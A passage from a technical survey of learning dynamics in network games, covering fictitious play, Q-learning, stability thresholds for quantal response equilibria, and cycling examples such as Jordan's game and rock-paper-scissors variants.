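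H is a best response when $r_{i-1} \ge 2r_{i+1}$. If all three players mixed in equilibrium, they would all be indifferent, so $r_3 = 2r_2$, $r_1 = 2r_3$ and $r_2 = 2r_1$. Together these give $r_1 = 8r_1$, which holds only if $r_1 = 0$. Ewerhart and Valkanova also rule out equilibria in which only some players mix, leaving only the peaceful equilibrium, where everyone chooses L.

Yet play can cycle through the points (2/7, 4/7, 1/7), (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) and (4/7, 1/7, 2/7) forever. At the first point, player 1 compares $r_3 = 1/7$ with $2r_2 = 8/7$ and chooses L. Player 2 compares 2/7 with 2/7, and player 3 compares 4/7 with 4/7, so both are indifferent. If player 2 chooses L and player 3 chooses H, the averages move toward (0, 0, 1) and reach (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) halfway there. Along the way, player 2 strictly prefers L because $r_1$ falls while $r_3$ rises. Player 1 also prefers L until the halfway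 point, where $r_3 = 2r_2$. Player 1 now has the 1/7 share that player 3 had at the start, and chooses H next.

Each leg moves the averages halfway to their target, so it lasts as long as all the play before it. The averages therefore keep swinging, however long the history of play becomes.

Player 3 is indifferent throughout this leg, because $r_1$ and $r_2$ shrink in proportion. If player 3 chose L instead, all three averages would go straight to zero. This path therefore depends on how player 3 breaks the tie, but other paths approach the same cycle without relying on ties. Suppose the averages are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Player 1 strictly prefers H and the others strictly prefer L, until the averages reach (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and player 2 also switches to H. Player 1 returns to L at about (0.62, 0.14, 0.29), close to the corner (4/7, 1/7, 2/7), and the path keeps getting closer to the triangle.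 Learning does settle from some other starting points. For example, if the three averages are equal and positive, everyone chooses L from then on.

### A triangle of coordination games

In the second counterexample, every edge game is a weighted potential game. Each player earns 5 for coordinating with the previous player and 1 for coordinating with the next. Players 1 and 2 coordinate by choosing the same action, H or L, and so do players 2 and 3. Players 3 and 1 coordinate by choosing different actions. With $r_i$ again the share of H, the best responses are:

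- Player 1 chooses H if $5r_3 - r_2 \le 2$.
- Player 2 chooses H if $5r_1 + r_3 \ge 3$.
- Player 3 chooses H if $5r_2 - r_1 \ge 2$.

In the only equilibrium, each player chooses H with probability one half.

Suppose the averages start at (4/9, 8/9, 7/9). Player 1 has $5r_3 - r_2 = 3$ and chooses L, player 3 has $5r_2 - r_1 = 4$ and chooses H, and player 2 has $5r_1 + r_3 = 3$ and is just switching from H to L. The averages move toward (0, 0, 1). Halfway there, at (2/9, 4/9, 8/9), $5r_2 - r_1$ has fallen to 2, so player 3 switches to L. With everyone on L, the averages halve to (1/9, 2/9, 4/9), where player 1 becomes indifferent and switches to H. The third leg ends at (5/9, 1/9, 2/9), which is the starting point with H and L exchanged. Three more legs, with H and L exchanged, return the averages to the starting point and complete the hexagon.

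Players are indifferent only at the corners of the hexagon, unlike in the conflict triangle. Ewerhart and Valkanova also show a simulated path that starts away from the hexagon and approaches it.

Play cycles because player 2 mostly copies player 1, player 3 mostly copies player 2, and player 1 mostly does the opposite of player 3. When player 1 switches actions, player 2 tends to follow, then player 3, which gives player 1 a reason to switch back. (Jordan's three-player matching pennies, which the next section discusses, removes the weaker incentives entirely.) Learning would reach equilibrium if coordination were worth the same to both players on every edge, because the triangle would then have an exact potential. It would also reach equilibrium if any one of the three edges were missing, because the graph would then be a path.

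### What remains of Miyasawa's theorem

By Miyasawa's theorem, fictitious play converges in every nondegenerate game between two players with two actions each. Ewerhart and Valkanova generalise this to arbitrary graphs of two-action players, but only when the edge games are all conflicts with equal valuations or all have exact potentials.

To check these conditions, let $b_{ij}$ be the change in $i$'s gain from choosing H when neighbour $j$ switches from L to H. An edge game with two actions per player has an exact potential if $b_{ij} = b_{ji}$. If $b_{ij} = -b_{ji}$, it is zero-sum apart from payoff terms that a player's own choice doesn't affect. In the conflict triangle, the two numbers on each edge are −1/2 and 1/4, which have opposite signs, as in a zero-sum game, but different sizes. In the coordination triangle they are 2 and 10, or −2 and −10, which have the same sign, as an exact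 potential requires, but again different sizes. On a tree, rescaling players' payoffs can make the sizes match, so only the signs matter.

The two-player theorem needs no such conditions, because a two-by-two game without weakly dominated or identical actions always has the same best responses as a zero-sum game or a game with identical payoffs. In a network, having the same best responses on every edge is not enough, because agents add up payoffs across edges. If an agent prefers different actions on two edges, its best response to both depends on how strong each preference is.

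Cai and Daskalakis (2011), in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games*, found that cycles with unequal stakes also make equilibria hard to compute. They study strictly competitive games, in which any change that benefits one player hurts the other. Such a game is a zero-sum game with each player's payoffs multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant. A linear program can solve a single game of this kind and, with rescaling, a tree of them. On general graphs, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

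### When some neighbours compete and others cooperate

In a mixed network, some edge games are zero-sum and others have identical payoffs. Ewerhart and Valkanova doubt that any general convergence result holds for such networks, though they give no counterexample.

Fictitious play can fail to converge even with two players, as in Shapley's game. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) proves that every game is the sum of a common-interest game and a game that is zero-sum apart from amounts players cannot influence. Shapley's game can be split this way by taking half the sum and half the difference of the two players' payoffs. In the first part, both players earn 1/2 at each of the six outcomes in the cycle. In the second, player 1 wins 1/2 from player 2 if they name the same number and loses 1/2 if player 2 names the number just before player 1's. Fictitious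 play converges in each part but not in their sum.

Fictitious play does converge on some networks that mix cooperation and competition. If the network is a star whose centre has two actions, and the merged two-player game is nondegenerate, Berger's theorem guarantees convergence regardless of which outer players cooperate with the centre and which compete.

Learning can fail to settle in a row of four players, which is the smallest tree that is not a star. Each player shows heads or tails. Players 1 and 2 each earn 5 if they match and lose 5 if they differ, and the same goes for players 3 and 4. Player 2 also wins 8 from player 3 if they match and loses 8 to player 3 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, every player shows heads half the time.

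Suppose the players' shares of heads are 0.46, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.82. Player 3 expects to gain 3.2 from player 4 by showing heads and to lose 3.2 to player 2, so player 3 is indifferent and about to switch to tails. The others show heads. Play then continues as follows:

| Shares of heads at the start of the leg | Faces shown during the leg | Why the leg ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46, 0.70, 0.90, 0.82 | H, H, T, H | Player 3's share falls to one half, so player 4 switches |
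| 0.70, 0.83, 0.50, 0.90 | H, H, T, T | Player 2 becomes indifferent and switches |
| 0.82, 0.90, 0.30, 0.54 | H, T, T, T | Player 2's share falls to one half, so player 1 switches |

The third row is the first row in reverse order, with heads and tails swapped for players 3 and 4. This relabelling leaves the game unchanged, so the same two legs repeat with the roles changed, and after eight legs the shares return to their starting values. The graph has no cycle and none of its edges needs rescaling, so mixing the two kinds of edge is enough to stop learning from settling.

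### Teams

The row of four is also a contest between two teams, in which players 1 and 2 cooperate with each other, as do players 3 and 4.

Cai and Daskalakis proved that finding an equilibrium in a mixed network is PPAD-complete, even when the players form three groups that cooperate internally and compete with each other. The case of two groups remained open until Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved it PPAD-complete too in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026). For team games in general, the problem is PPAD-complete even with two players on each side and only an approximate equilibrium required. When one side has a single player, the problem is complete for the smaller class of problems in both PPAD and PLS.

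Anagnostides and colleagues think this result explains why certain natural learning algorithms fail in two-against-two games. It implies that no simple rule can get close to equilibrium quickly in all such games, unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient algorithm. It does not rule out slow convergence. Learning can also cycle in a game that is easy to solve, such as the row of four, whose equilibrium takes a few lines to find by hand.

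Changing the learning rule can help. *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2024) proposes a rule in which players keep a tally of the other teams' joint actions but respond to their own teammates' most recent actions. In one version, only one randomly chosen member of each team revises at a time, using a logit response, while the others repeat their last action. Teammates can then coordinate on a joint action while the tally of the other teams changes slowly.

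Donmez and colleagues prove that average play approaches a near team-Nash equilibrium, in which no team could gain much by changing its joint strategy. In the limit, these possible gains sum to at most $(\ln |A|)/\beta$ across teams, where $|A|$ is the number of combinations of everyone's actions. For the row of four, this bound is about $2.8/\beta$. In an exact team-Nash equilibrium of that game, teammates always show matching faces, and each pair shows heads half the time. Each player also shows heads half the time in the Nash equilibrium, but there teammates sometimes mismatch.

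### Conformists and contrarians

Another kind of mixed network has conformists, who want to match their neighbours, and contrarians, who want to differ from them. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (2021) studies when such networks have pure equilibria. A conformist and a contrarian joined by an edge play matching pennies, so a network of just these two has no pure equilibrium. In larger networks, whether one exists depends on the graph, on which players are conformists, and on how many neighbours must choose an action before a conformist follows. Even when pure equilibria exist, players who revise their actions one at a time may be unable to reach them from some starting points.

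*Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (2020) shows that a pure equilibrium exists if the conformists form a cohesive set. When players follow a simple majority, this means that at least half of each conformist's neighbours are conformists. If all conformists choose the same action, none of them gains by switching, whatever the contrarians do. With the conformists' actions fixed, the contrarians play a potential game among themselves, which has a pure equilibrium.

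Without cohesion, fictitious play can cycle. Suppose two conformists are neighbours, and each is also a neighbour of two contrarians, who are not neighbours of each other. Every player earns 1 for each neighbour they succeed with and loses 1 for each neighbour they don't. Only one of a conformist's three neighbours is a conformist, and the network has no pure equilibrium. If the two conformists start with the same share of heads, and the two contrarians do too, the shares, with the conformists' listed first, can repeat the cycle (3/4, 3/8), (1/2, 1/4), (1/4, 5/8), (1/2, 3/4). Everybody shows tails between the first pair and the second. The contrarians switch to heads when the conformists' share drops below one half, and the conformists switch once the average share among their neighbours rises back to one half.

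### A little competition

Learning still comes close to equilibrium if the competitive part of a game is small enough. In *Dynamics in near-potential games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013) define the distance $\delta$ between two games as the largest difference between them in what any player gains from a change of action. If a game with finitely many equilibria is close enough to a potential game, fictitious play ends up in a small neighbourhood of its equilibria. The neighbourhood shrinks as $\delta$ goes to zero.

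Candogan and colleagues give an example in which two employees each choose to work, shirk at the office or shirk at home. Their payoffs are identical except when they shirk in the same place, when one gains 1 and the other loses 1. Each earns 90 if both work. Replacing the gain and loss with zeros gives a potential game at distance 1 from the original. From this alone, Candogan and colleagues deduce that in the long run each employee works at least 88 per cent of the time.

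The same reasoning applies to a mixed network with low stakes on its competitive edges, since removing those edges leaves a potential network with nearly the same payoffs. The nearby game must be a potential game, however; it is not enough that learning settles in it. In another of their examples, two players earn $1+\theta$ each for choosing the same one of three actions. When they choose different actions, one earns 1 and the other 0, in a rock-paper-scissors pattern. Fictitious play converges to a pure equilibrium from any pure starting point. If the payoff for matching is $1-\theta$ instead, play cycles as in Shapley's game, even when $\theta$ is tiny.

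## How much randomness in choice makes an equilibrium stable?

The players who cycled in the previous section all chose exact best responses. If $\beta = 0$, agents choose all actions with equal probability, regardless of their beliefs, and beliefs converge directly to the only QRE. So in a game where players cycle under exact best responses but have only one QRE when they choose with some randomness, that QRE may attract nearby beliefs when $\beta$ is low and stop attracting them at some higher value. For simple networks, this value can be calculated from the payoffs and the graph.

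### The stability test

Suppose beliefs start a small distance from a QRE, and let $\varepsilon$ be the list of all the deviations. Beliefs follow $d\mu_i/ds = x_i - \mu_i$, and for small deviations the logit responses change in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Hence

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{ds} = (J - I)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ contains the derivatives of each population's response with respect to its beliefs about its neighbours. If $\nu$ is an eigenvalue of $J$, deviations along its eigenvector change like $e^{(\nu - 1)s}$. The QRE is stable if every $\nu$ has a real part below 1, and unstable if any has a real part above 1. Complex eigenvalues make the deviations rotate, so beliefs spiral in or out.

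With two actions, the probability of H is $1/(1+e^{-\beta D})$, where $D$ is the expected gain from choosing H instead of T. Its slope in $D$ is $\beta/4$ when the probability is one half. Let $b_{ij}$ again be the change in $i$'s gain from H when neighbour $j$ switches to H. At a QRE where everyone plays H with probability one half, the entry of $J$ for $i$ and $j$ is $\beta b_{ij}/4$.

The test covers only small deviations and leaves out sampling noise. *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games* (Benaïm and Hirsch, 1999) connects the test to single players who draw their actions at random. If every combination of actions has positive probability, as it does with logit responses, play has zero probability of converging to an unstable QRE and a positive probability of converging to any given stable QRE.

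### A ring with one mismatch

In a ring of $n$ populations, each agent plays H or T. Agents in populations 1 to $n-1$ earn 1 if they match the next population and lose 1 if they don't. Agents in population $n$ earn 1 if they mismatch population 1 and lose 1 if they match it. The only QRE has everyone playing H half the time. If population 1 played H more than half the time, population $n$ would play it less than half the time, and so would every population before it, including population 1, which is a contradiction.

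When the next population switches from T to H, an agent's payoff from H rises by 2 and its payoff from T falls by 2. So $b_{ij}$ is 4, or −4 for population $n$, and

$$\frac{d\varepsilon_i}{ds} = -\varepsilon_i + \beta\,\varepsilon_{i+1} \;\; (i < n), \qquad \frac{d\varepsilon_n}{ds} = -\varepsilon_n - \beta\,\varepsilon_1 .$$

Applying $J$ a total of $n$ times takes each deviation once around the ring, which multiplies it by $\beta^n$ and reverses its sign. The eigenvalues therefore satisfy $\nu^n = -\beta^n$, so they are $\beta$ times the $n$th roots of −1. The largest real part among them is $\beta\cos(\pi/n)$, and deviations grow at a rate of at most

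$$-1 + \beta\cos(\pi/n).$$

| Populations in the ring | The QRE loses stability above |
|---|---|
| 2 | never |
| 3 | $\beta = 2$ |
| 4 | $\beta = 1.41$ |
| 5 | $\beta = 1.24$ |
| 10 | $\beta = 1.05$ |
| 100 | $\beta = 1.0005$ |

Two populations play matching pennies, and their deviations rotate but always shrink at rate 1. In a long ring, deviations can change gradually from one population to the next, so that their sign has reversed by the time they come back to population 1. Neighbours then deviate in nearly the same direction and reinforce each other almost as strongly as if no population wanted to mismatch.

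These cycles are slow. With three populations and $\beta$ just above 2, one cycle takes about 3.6 units of $s$, during which the total weight in each tally grows 38-fold. The first thousand rounds contain fewer than two cycles.

The test also applies to two networks from the previous section in which exact players cycle. In the triangle of coordination games with stakes of 5 and 1, the largest real part of $\nu$ is $3\beta/2$, so smooth play is stable only below $\beta = 2/3$. In the row of four players with two cooperating pairs, the largest real part is $3\beta$, so the threshold is $1/3$.

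### Jordan's game

The ring of three with one player at each vertex is the three-player matching pennies game that Jordan (1993) introduced in *Three Problems in Learning Mixed-Strategy Equilibria*. He showed that exact fictitious play need not converge in this game, although it has only one equilibrium.

Suppose the players' shares of heads are 0.50, 0.69 and 0.81, and player 1's share is rising. Player 3, who wants to differ from player 1, switches to tails, while players 1 and 2 keep showing heads. When player 3's share has fallen to one half, the shares are 0.69, 0.81 and 0.50. Player 2 then switches to tails, followed by player 1. When player 1's share has fallen back to one half, the shares are 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19, which is the starting point with heads and tails exchanged. The players then switch back to heads in the same order, which completes the cycle.

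Solving for the corners shows that each leg lasts 1.618 times (the golden ratio) as long as the one before. Exact play approaches this cycle from every starting point except those on one line through the equilibrium. On that line, players 1 and 3 deviate from one half by the same amount and player 2 by the opposite amount, so all three shares return to one half together. The players do better in the cycle than in equilibrium because two players win 1 and one loses 1 at each of the cycle's six outcomes, whereas in equilibrium they also sometimes reach the two outcomes where all three lose.

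Benaïm and Hirsch studied this game with smooth responses. Their players receive random payoff shocks, and the results depend on the probability density of the difference between the shocks to a player's two actions. For logit responses, this density equals $\beta/4$ at zero. The eigenvalue equation in their proof implies that the equilibrium is unstable if the product of the three players' densities at zero exceeds 1/8. For logit players this means $(\beta/4)^3 > 1/8$, or $\beta > 2$, which agrees with the ring calculation. The paper prints 2 instead of 1/8, which seems to be a mistake and would put the logit threshold at about 5.

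Above the threshold, play converges to equilibrium with probability zero. If the noise is also analytic, as logit noise is, play approaches one of a finite number of closed loops with probability one. Benaïm and Hirsch rule out anything more complicated by relabelling player 2's actions so that every player wants to mismatch the next player. A theorem about such competitive systems then shows that long-run behaviour stays on a two-dimensional surface, where a noiseless path cannot cross itself, so the only possibilities are rest points and closed loops.

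In the other direction, Benaïm and Hirsch prove that play converges with probability one if each density stays below 1/2 for all differences between −2 and 2. Logit players meet this condition whenever $\beta < 2$, so the two results together cover every value except 2. For other kinds of noise, some cases meet neither condition. Benaïm and Hirsch leave open what happens in those cases, including whether convergence and cycling could both have positive probability in the same game.

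Mukherji, McCabe and Runkle (2000) had people play a three-person matching-pennies game in the laboratory. When the players knew all the payoffs and could see everyone's actions, the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that play followed the mixed equilibrium. This is only weak evidence against slow cycles, which can be hard to detect in a short experiment.

### Coordination on a graph

Now suppose that agents on any connected graph earn 1 for each neighbour they match and nothing for a mismatch. Everyone playing H half the time is again a QRE. Each $b_{ij}$ is 2, so $J = \tfrac{\beta}{2}G$, where $G$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. If $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of $G$, the uniform QRE loses stability when

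$$\beta\rho > 2.$$

| Graph with $n$ vertices | $\rho$ | Threshold for $\beta$, $n = 10$ | Threshold for $\beta$, $n = 101$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | $2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Star | $\sqrt{n-1}$ | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Complete graph | $n-1$ | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The thresholds differ because agents with more neighbours respond more sharply. If agents averaged payoffs over their neighbours instead of adding them up, the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled matrix would be 1, and the threshold would be $\beta = 2$ on every graph.

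When the equilibrium is unstable, beliefs still converge to a QRE because the network has an exact potential. Deviations from the unstable equilibrium do not rotate, since $G$ is symmetric and so has real eigenvalues. The eigenvector for $\rho$ has only positive entries, so all populations drift toward the same action. On a star, the centre initially moves $\sqrt{n-1}$ times as far as each outer population. On a ring with $\beta = 1.5$, there are two stable QREs in which all populations choose alike, playing H with probability 0.93 in one and 0.07 in the other.

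Unequal stakes need not cause cycling either, if every player wants to match its neighbours. Suppose three such players form a triangle, and the two players on an edge may have different stakes in matching. The network may then have no potential, but Benaïm and Hirsch prove that smooth play with logit noise still converges with probability one. For more than three players, they prove only that it converges with positive probability, and conjecture that it always does.

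### How Q-learning differs from smooth fictitious play

Much of the recent work on noise and stability in networks concerns Q-learning, a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning. A Q-learner has no beliefs about its neighbours. It keeps a score for each action and applies the logit rule to the scores. If $r_{i,a}(t)$ is the payoff of action $a$ against the neighbours' current play, the score changes by

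$$Q_{i,a}(t+1) = Q_{i,a}(t) + \alpha\,\big[r_{i,a}(t) - Q_{i,a}(t)\big],$$

with a constant learning rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In Hu and colleagues' model of smooth fictitious play, the payoff that an agent expects from an action follows almost the same rule:

$$u_{i,a}(t+1) = u_{i,a}(t) + \frac{1}{\lambda + t + 1}\,\big[r_{i,a}(t) - u_{i,a}(t)\big].$$

This is the belief update multiplied by the payoff matrices.

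Both processes stop only when the expected payoffs equal the actual ones, so their rest points are the QREs. Papers on Q-learning usually express the noise as an exploration rate $T = 1/\beta$.

The paths differ because a Q-learner gives recent payoffs more weight, while a fictitious player weights all rounds equally. But in continuous time, if everyone has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and the scores start at the payoffs a fictitious player would expect, both processes follow the same path at different speeds. Progress along the path is measured by $\alpha t$ for Q-learning and by $\ln(\lambda + t + 1)$ for fictitious play. Near a cycle, Q-learners therefore take about the same number of rounds for each turn, while fictitious players take longer each time. Q-learners can also start with scores that don't correspond to any belief about their neighbours.

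In discrete rounds, Q-learning's constant step size can make the QRE unstable. When two populations of smooth fictitious players play matching pennies, their QRE is stable at every $\beta$ because their steps shrink. Q-learners keep overshooting by the same proportion, so their QRE is stable only if $\beta^2 < 2/\alpha - 1$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it loses stability when $\beta$ reaches about 4.4.

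The update above uses the payoff of every action, including those the agent did not choose. Agents who learn only from the payoffs they receive, as in individual Q-learning, are harder to analyse. According to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025), convergence results for individual Q-learning exist only for two-player zero-sum games and for two-player partnership games with countably many Nash equilibria.

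### How much noise is always enough

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, look for an exploration rate that guarantees convergence in continuous time from every start. Their conditions use the quantity

$$\sigma = \max_{\text{edges } ij}\,\big\lVert A_{ij} + A_{ji}^{\top}\big\rVert ,$$

where the norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The sum $A_{ij} + A_{ji}^{\top}$ gives the two neighbours' combined payoffs. It is zero in a zero-sum game, and for given $A_{ij}$ it is large if the neighbours' interests coincide. The QRE is unique and Q-learning converges to it if any one of these conditions holds for every agent:

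- $T$ exceeds the agent's number of neighbours times the most that one neighbour's switch can change the payoff of any of the agent's actions.
- $T$ exceeds $\sigma/2$ times the largest number of neighbours that any agent has.
- Every edge has the same game, and $T$ exceeds $\sigma\rho/2$.

None of these depends directly on the number of agents. On a ring, $\rho$ and the number of neighbours are both 2 however long the ring is. If every edge is zero-sum, $\sigma = 0$ and any positive amount of noise is enough, as the theorem for zero-sum networks also implies.

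For smooth fictitious play, the Lyapunov function $L$ used for zero-sum networks gives a weaker requirement. Take all the weights in $L$ to be 1, and let $z_i = x_i - \mu_i$. Without assuming that payoffs sum to zero, the calculation gives

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \sum_i\sum_{j \text{ next to } i} z_i^{\top}A_{ij}z_j \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i z_i^{\top}(\ln x_i - \ln \mu_i).$$

The first term is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\rho\,|z|^2$, because each edge contributes at most $\sigma|z_i||z_j|$. The second sum is at least $2|z|^2$, because both $x_i$ and $\mu_i$ are probabilities that sum to one. So $L$ falls until beliefs reach a QRE whenever

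$$\beta\sigma\rho < 4,$$

which is the same as $T > \sigma\rho/4$. The same bounds show that there is only one QRE. This halves the third condition of Hussain and colleagues and allows a different game on every edge.

In the coordination game $\sigma = 2$, so the condition becomes $\beta\rho < 2$, which is exactly the stability threshold. In the ring with one mismatch, the condition guarantees convergence when $\beta < 1$ for any $n > 2$. This bound is half the true threshold when $n = 3$ and close to the true threshold when the ring is long.

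Hussain and colleagues also simulated Q-learning with 15 agents, using a version of Shapley's game on every edge. The agents needed much more exploration for play to converge on a complete graph than on a ring. As the number of agents grew, the smallest exploration rate at which play converged stayed level on the ring, rose roughly linearly on the complete graph, and rose more slowly on the star. The agents needed less exploration in a nearly zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors, where $\sigma$ is at most 0.05, compared with 2 in the Shapley network.

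### Random graphs

Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, apply this approach to random graphs. In the simplest kind, each pair of $N$ agents is joined with probability $p$, so an agent has $p(N-1)$ neighbours on average. They prove that with probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$\rho \le (N-1)p + \sqrt{2(N-1)p(1-p)\ln\tfrac{2N}{\epsilon}} + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2N}{\epsilon}.$$

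If every edge has the same game, Q-learning then converges to a unique QRE when $T$ exceeds $\sigma$ times this bound. (The paper's main theorems omit the factor $\sigma$, but the lemma they rely on includes it, and without it doubling all payoffs would leave the condition unchanged.) If the average number of neighbours stays fixed as $N$ grows, the bound grows only logarithmically with $N$. The largest $N$ for which a given amount of noise $T$ is sufficient can therefore grow exponentially with $T$.

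The bound is loose for sparse graphs. With 150 agents and $p = 0.05$, the average number of neighbours is about 7.5, but the bound that holds with 95 per cent probability is about 24. In the rock-paper-scissors variant that Leonte and colleagues simulated, $\sigma$ is 0.2, so the lemma requires $T$ to be above 4.9. Their simulated agents converged with $T$ below 2 at this density, even with more than 150 agents. With $p = 0.75$, convergence could fail with as few as 25 agents.

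Each simulation ran for 4,000 rounds. The same pattern appeared in conflict networks with random payoffs, where the edge games differ and the theorems do not apply. In networks of 200 agents divided into five communities, agents in sparser communities tended to need less exploration to settle than agents in denser ones. A single exploration rate for the whole network may be higher than some agents need.

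### Chaotic learning

Learning that fails to settle may also be chaotic, meaning that paths from almost identical starting points separate exponentially fast. Sanders, Farmer and Galla found in 2018 that chaos becomes more common in random games as the number of players grows. In their games, each player's payoff depended on everyone else's actions.

*Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) extends this analysis by varying how closely the players' payoffs are aligned. Above a critical exploration rate, Q-learning converges to one QRE. In simulations below that rate, learning was chaotic when interests conflicted, sometimes cycled when payoffs were nearly unrelated, and converged when interests were aligned, but to different QREs from different starting points. The critical rate rises with the number of players and with the alignment of their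 payoffs. In games with many players, it is about twice as high when payoffs are identical as when they sum to zero. A high critical rate can therefore reflect the existence of several equilibria rather than chaotic learning.

Chaos can also appear with two players if the game changes with their play. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studies a matching-pennies game that moves between two states. If the players care only about immediate rewards, learning in each state proceeds separately. If they also value future rewards, learning without exploration can be chaotic, and adding exploration can suppress the chaos.

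### What the noise costs

More noise usually moves a QRE further from Nash equilibrium. Hussain and colleagues measure this by how much an agent could gain at the QRE by switching to its best action. By the logit rule, the payoff of action $a$ equals $T\ln x_a$ plus a constant, so the possible gain is exactly

$$T\Big[\max_a \ln x_a - \sum_a x_a \ln x_a\Big].$$

With two actions, this is never more than about $0.28\,T$. At the threshold for the coordination game, $T$ is 1 on a ring and 50 on a complete graph with 101 vertices, so the limits are about 0.28 and 14. Each is about 14 per cent of the most an agent can earn on that graph, because the complete graph needs 50 times as much noise as the ring and its payoffs are also 50 times as large.

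On a star with 100 outer populations, the threshold is $T = 5$, and the same noise affects the centre and the outer populations very differently. An outer agent can gain at most 1 by choosing the better action, so it chooses that action with probability at most 0.55. The centre can gain up to 100, and when the gain is that large it almost never chooses the worse action.

Hussain and colleagues propose a way to reduce the payoff that agents lose through noise. A central controller starts with enough noise to guarantee convergence and lets the agents learn. It then repeatedly lowers the exploration rate of whichever agent could gain most by switching actions, and stops when play no longer settles. They tested this on 500 random games with two actions and 15 agents in a ring. Over 150,000 rounds, the agents' possible gains from switching generally fell.

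Agents can earn well below the maximum even when none of them could gain by switching. In the coordination game, the uniform QRE is also a Nash equilibrium, but on a ring each agent earns only 1 out of a possible 2 at this equilibrium. If $\beta$ rises from below 1 to 1.5, the uniform QRE becomes unstable and the populations settle on mostly the same action, which earns each agent about 1.74.

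## What changes when agents also play against their own population?

The network model leaves out play within a population. But animals compete for food with their own species as well as with others, and traders bargain with both visitors and people from their own village. Including such meetings in the graph requires a loop, an edge from a vertex to itself. The standard case in evolutionary game theory, a single population whose members play only each other, is one vertex with a loop, so the network model does not cover it.

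When two agents from the same population play each other, they have the same actions and the same payoff matrix $A$. If all agents share the belief $\mu$ about their population, that belief evolves as $d\mu/ds = x - \mu$, where $x$ is the logit response to $\mu$ itself.

Two populations that play this game with each other have two beliefs, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. If these start equal, they stay equal, and both follow the single-population equation. A theorem that two populations converge from all initial beliefs therefore also applies to one population. A convergence theorem for one population doesn't extend to two, because the two beliefs can move away from each other.

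### One population

In Hofbauer and Sandholm's single-population model, two agents from a larger group play in each round, and both of their actions go into one public tally. Smooth fictitious play converges in zero-sum and potential games, as it does between two players, and in two more classes:

- Supermodular games, in which the actions have an order and a higher action becomes more attractive when the opponent chooses a higher one. The stag hunt is an example. Here almost every noiseless path converges to a QRE.
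- Games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

Maynard Smith and Price introduced the ESS in 1973. If a few mutants with another strategy enter a population that plays an ESS, the mutants earn less than the original members. Formally, $x^*$ is an ESS if $x^{*\top}Ax > x^{\top}Ax$ for every other strategy $x$ close to $x^*$. It is interior if it uses every action. All actions then earn the same against $x^*$, and the condition becomes

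$$z^{\top}Az < 0 \quad \text{for every } z \ne 0 \text{ whose entries sum to zero.}$$

When some agents in the population switch actions, their new actions become less attractive relative to their old ones.

This is what the convergence proof needs. Let $L$ again be the most an agent could gain, counting entropy, by switching from $\mu$ to its best smooth response:

$$L(\mu) = \max_y\Big[y^{\top}A\mu + \frac{1}{\beta}H(y)\Big] - \mu^{\top}A\mu - \frac{1}{\beta}H(\mu).$$

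With $z = x - \mu$, differentiating gives

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = z^{\top}Az - \frac{1}{\beta}\,z^{\top}(\ln x - \ln\mu).$$

The first term is never positive if the game has an interior ESS, and the second lowers $L$ unless $x = \mu$. $L$ is also strictly convex, so there is only one QRE, and beliefs converge to it from every starting point. Hofbauer had already proved convergence for exact players in 1995. For them, the same calculation gives $dL/ds = z^{\top}Az - L$, so $L$ shrinks at least as fast as in a zero-sum game.

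### Rock-paper-scissors with heavy losses

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors earns $a$, a loss costs $b$ and a tie earns nothing. Then $z^{\top}Az = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)|z|^2$, so playing each action a third of the time is an ESS if wins are larger than losses. If losses are larger, linearising around this equilibrium shows that beliefs spiral outward when

$$\beta(b-a) > 6.$$

*Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) analyzes a rock-paper-scissors game in which every win earns 1, but rock and scissors lose 3 when beaten and paper loses 2. The only Nash equilibrium has shares of 0.28 for rock, 0.31 for paper and 0.41 for scissors. If agents always choose a best response to their beliefs, those beliefs approach a triangle around the equilibrium, with corners at (0.60, 0.10, 0.30), (0.22, 0.67, 0.11) and (0.08, 0.23, 0.69). If agents also weight all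 past rounds equally, the number of past rounds grows 18-fold on each trip around the triangle, so average play never settles.

Average play does settle if agents gradually forget, multiplying the weight of every past observation by $\delta < 1$ in each round. Beliefs still go around the triangle, but each trip now takes about $2.9/(1-\delta)$ rounds, or 290 when $\delta = 0.99$. As $\delta$ approaches 1 and the noise in choices disappears, average play approaches the time average of the triangle, about (0.29, 0.34, 0.37).

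Someone who recorded only average play could easily mistake this for the Nash equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues think this may explain why average prices in some market experiments matched a mixed equilibrium that is unstable under most learning models. Cason, Friedman and Wagener re-examined the data from one of these experiments and found clear cycles.

### When agents want to differ

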